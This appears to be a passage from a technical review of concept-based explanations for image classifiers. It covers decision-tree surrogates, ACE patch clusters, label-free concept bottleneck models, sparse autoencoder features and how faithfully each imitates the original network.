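A model may not be able to recognise an attribute in an image even when the attribute has a sensible name. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and Großmann (2026) tested three vision-language models with four decision trees that a language model had drafted and people had refined. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did worse when they answered a tree's questions one by one than when they named the class directly. They were also 9.5 to 13.8 points better at recalling which attributes a class has than at recognising those attributes in pictures.

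### What people made of the trees

Wan and colleagues ran three studies that compared the trees with heatmaps. In the first, people saw explanations for three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to pick that one. They were right in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with heatmaps. The researchers call this nearly three times better. But guessing would give about 200, so the trees helped only a little, and the heatmaps actively misled people. (The task hid the tree's final decision, where about 37 percent of its errors occur, so a high score was impossible.)

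In the second study, people classified very blurry images. They saw the tree's prediction with its path, and an ordinary network's prediction with a heatmap. The two predictions always differed, and each was right 30 percent of the time. People agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the network in 167.

Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust. I don't think it is a welcome one, because the tree was more convincing than the network without being more reliable. The third study had a similar result. Of 374 people who chose between explanations of the same prediction, 65.9 percent preferred the tree's, and this rose to 73.5 percent when the prediction was wrong.

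### Clusters of image patches

A surrogate that gives reasons needs smaller concepts than "animal". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which searches image patches for such concepts. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into roughly 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and clusters the segments by their activations in one layer. After removing segments that fit their cluster poorly, it uses TCAV to measure how strongly each cluster affects the class score.

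ACE produces unnamed clusters of similar image patches, such as tyres from police vans. To test whether people could make sense of these clusters, the researchers asked 30 participants to find the odd one out among six images. Participants succeeded 99 percent of the time with ACE's clusters and 97 percent with hand-labelled concepts. When participants described a cluster in one word, an average of 56 percent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

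That difference would matter in a surrogate, because a rule about faces and a rule about people give different predictions for somebody photographed from behind. The participants could all see that the patches belonged together, but this didn't show where the cluster's boundary was.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the importance of the clusters directly, without fitting a surrogate to them. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Inception reached about 80 percent of its original accuracy using only the five most important concepts. They also pasted the top four concepts of each class at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80 percent of these collages correctly.

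Finding concepts without labels can reveal ones that nobody would have listed in advance. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

One could turn ACE into a surrogate by treating each cluster's centre as a concept vector, as Schwalbe describes it, and fitting a linear model to the network's outputs. But ACE works on one class at a time, so tyres on police vans and tractors would be separate concepts until somebody merged them. Researchers still use ACE, and *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute its concept vectors.

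### Concepts written as text

Another approach starts with a list of concepts in words. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and its broader categories. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a class name, because using the concept "cat" to explain why an image was classified as a cat would be circular.

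They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, instead of human labels. For each concept, they trained a weighted sum of an existing network's features to rise and fall with CLIP's scores. They dropped any concept whose match on held-out images was below 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. Each concept therefore has a name before training, and CLIP is used to check whether the learned feature fits it. This check takes little effort, but it repeats CLIP's mistakes, and the researchers warn that their method may work less well in specialised fields such as medicine.

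They then fitted a linear model with few non-zero weights to the concept scores. For ImageNet, the model used 4,505 concepts, with 25 to 35 per class, and classified 71.95 percent of images correctly, compared with 76.13 percent for the original ResNet-50. Its explanations make some errors easy to correct. When the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, setting the score for "a hat" to zero corrected the answer.

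### Roman law as an explanation for photographs

When a model's concept step and final step are both linear, the final step can undo the concept step, as with Schmalwasser and colleagues' random mixtures. The model's accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that its concepts mean anything. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from an article on Roman law. Both versions still correctly classified more than 85 percent of photographs in ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

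The proposed remedy is to put a simple nonlinear function inside the step that computes the concepts. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings then lowers accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.47 percent to around 60 percent, so the choice of concepts does affect the result. But the model still does far better with meaningless concepts than the 1 percent expected from guessing.

Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a list of concepts before any training. They measure how evenly each image's concept scores spread over its 100 strongest concepts, because they expect a good list to produce a few high scores. This measure, entropy, has a maximum of 4.61. On ImageNet100 it was 3.66 for sensible concepts and 4.57 for random strings. On the bird photographs, though, the attributes that people had labelled did only slightly better than random strings, at 4.31 compared with 4.55.

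### Splitting activations into sparse features

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts in the network's own activations, as ACE does, but cover all classes at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a layer's activations $a$ into a list $h$, usually longer and mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activations from it:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

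ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $h$:

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The penalty pushes most entries to zero. The aim is for each remaining entry to stand for a single recognisable thing. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) split the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50 into 8,192 features, of which about 39 were active for an average image. They then removed the features that were rarely active. When they fed activations rebuilt from the features back into the network, it kept 96.6 percent of its accuracy on ImageNet, so the features contain most of the information it needs to classify images. This check resembles Yeh and colleagues' completeness test.

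Like ACE's clusters, the features have no names. One method names each feature with the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the feature's vector. *CFM* (2026) reports that this works for general concepts but fails for fine-grained ones, and proposes also using each feature's place in a hierarchy. De Santis and colleagues instead showed GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, then asked for a short description.

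They call the result "only a hypothesis". GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images for each name, and a new concept model trained on those labels supplies the surrogate's input in place of the original feature. The input therefore represents how GPT-4.1 applies the name, even if the original feature responded to something else. This makes the inputs more readable but less closely tied to the network.

GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels of bird attributes 69 percent of the time when it labelled 25 images at once, and 74 percent when it labelled one at a time. The human labels are noisy, so its real accuracy may be higher. Labelling all of ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250, instead of $370 in batches of 25. GPT-4.1 also made some mistakes when naming concepts. For skin lesions, some names described the tone of the surrounding skin, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the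 highlighting.

Some pipelines discard the names that an auditor would want. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to score the named features and favor those free of shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This is sensible for building a better classifier, but in a surrogate it would remove snow from the explanation of the husky and wolf classifier.

Depending on the autoencoder, a single feature may also capture only part of a concept. A feature that we would name "tench" may cover only some tenches. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested how well features match 15 known concepts. With ReLU autoencoders like the one above, several features together matched 13 of the concepts better than any single feature did. When the comparison included Top-K autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest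 values, a single Top-K feature was the best match for 12.

### How many concepts a decision uses

A model with thousands of concepts is readable only if each decision depends on a few. De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover 95 percent of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs. If four concepts contribute 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two cover 90 percent and the first three 98 percent, so the count is three. They then compared methods at an average of five concepts:

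| Model | ImageNet, 5 concepts | ImageNet, average over 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Text concepts from GPT-3 | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| Sparse features of CLIP, named by nearest word | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| Sparse features of the network, named by GPT-4.1 | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 76.15% |

The second row uses CLIP as its network, so it isn't a direct comparison with the ResNet-50. Still, taking concepts from the network itself clearly helped when the explanations had to be short.

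Keeping explanations short can also help guard against meaningless concepts. De Santis and colleagues replaced their bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label images for those. Real concepts did better than the random phrases with three to five concepts per decision, but only about as well with ten or more. An earlier method failed this test, matching the original network's accuracy with just one or two random phrases per decision. It had looked for each concept only in images of the class the concept belonged to, so learning "bird pizza" was nearly the same as learning the species.

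*FaCT* (2025) finds a similar trade-off on ImageNet, where more active concepts per image give higher accuracy. However, far fewer concepts are enough to cover 80 percent of the positive contributions to a single class score.

### Imitating a network or replacing it

Most of these systems begin with a trained network, but that doesn't make them surrogates. What matters is the target of the last training step:

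| System | Accuracy on ImageNet | Original network | Last step learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 76.60% | 77.23% | Correct labels |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 71.95% | 76.13% | Correct labels |
| De Santis and colleagues, 5 concepts | 72.18% | 76.15% | Correct labels |

Judging only by their accuracies, Oikarinen and colleagues' model and its ResNet-50 could agree on between 48 and 96 percent of images. Tapli and colleagues partly distill a teacher, a linear classifier over the same features, by training their model on both its outputs and the correct labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27 to 85.47 percent, but the teacher scored 91.30 percent, so the two still disagree on at least 5.8 percent of images.

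The clearest case of imitation is *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025). They keep the classifier frozen and train a small network to map the classifier's features into the vector space of a text encoder, which turns phrases into vectors. An image's class scores are then the similarities between its mapped features and the vectors for phrases such as "an image of a goldfish". The small network learns only from the classifier's probabilities, without correct labels.

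For a ResNet-50, this step kept 75.80 of the original 76.13 percent accuracy. But that figure is for the version without concepts. To add them, Sammani and colleagues compare the moved features $\tilde{f}$ with 20,000 common English words, after removing class names and their synonyms. They weight each word by its similarity to the class name:

$$S = \tilde{f}\,C^\top C\,U^\top$$

The rows of $C$ are the word vectors, and the rows of $U$ are the class vectors. This last stage involves no further training, so it is not fitted to the classifier's outputs.

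I'm not convinced that the words describe what the classifier detects. Training pulls an image of a goldfish towards the phrase for "goldfish", and "fins" lies near that phrase in the text encoder, so the image would score high on "fins" even if its fins were hidden. Also, if $C^\top C$ in the formula is the identity matrix, the concepts drop out, leaving the text-aligned classifier unchanged. A multiple of the identity would also leave its answers unchanged, and 20,000 random vectors would give something fairly close to that, so, as with Roman law, a good match wouldn't be evidence that the words are right.

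*AnyBottle*, by Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), uses the original network's errors of imitation to choose the concepts. It starts with one sparse feature and fits the chosen features to the outputs of a teacher, an opaque classifier, by least squares. The part of the teacher's outputs that remains unexplained is the residual $R$. It then looks at the images with the largest residuals, finds regions that matter to the teacher but not yet to the student, and considers the features active there. If $c_j$ lists feature $j$'s values over all images, the next feature is the one with the highest

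$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

Suppose the residuals on three images are 0.6, −0.1 and −0.5. A feature that is 1 on the first image and 0 on the others scores 0.6, while one that is 1 on all three scores 0.

The features are named last, when only a few dozen are left. With so few, a person can review the whole list, and checks that take more work become practical, such as editing an image to see whether a feature responds to the colour or the shape. Stammer and colleagues tested this on small datasets and subsets of ImageNet with 10 to 20 classes, so the list may not stay this short with 1,000.

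Their final model still learns from the correct labels, but while choosing features, they track the share of the variation in the teacher's outputs that the selection explains, which is the $R^2$ measure of fidelity. Fitting the final model to the teacher's outputs as well, and reporting $R^2$ on new images, would turn the method into distillation with very little extra work. The same change would be just as easy for the linear models of Oikarinen and De Santis and their colleagues.
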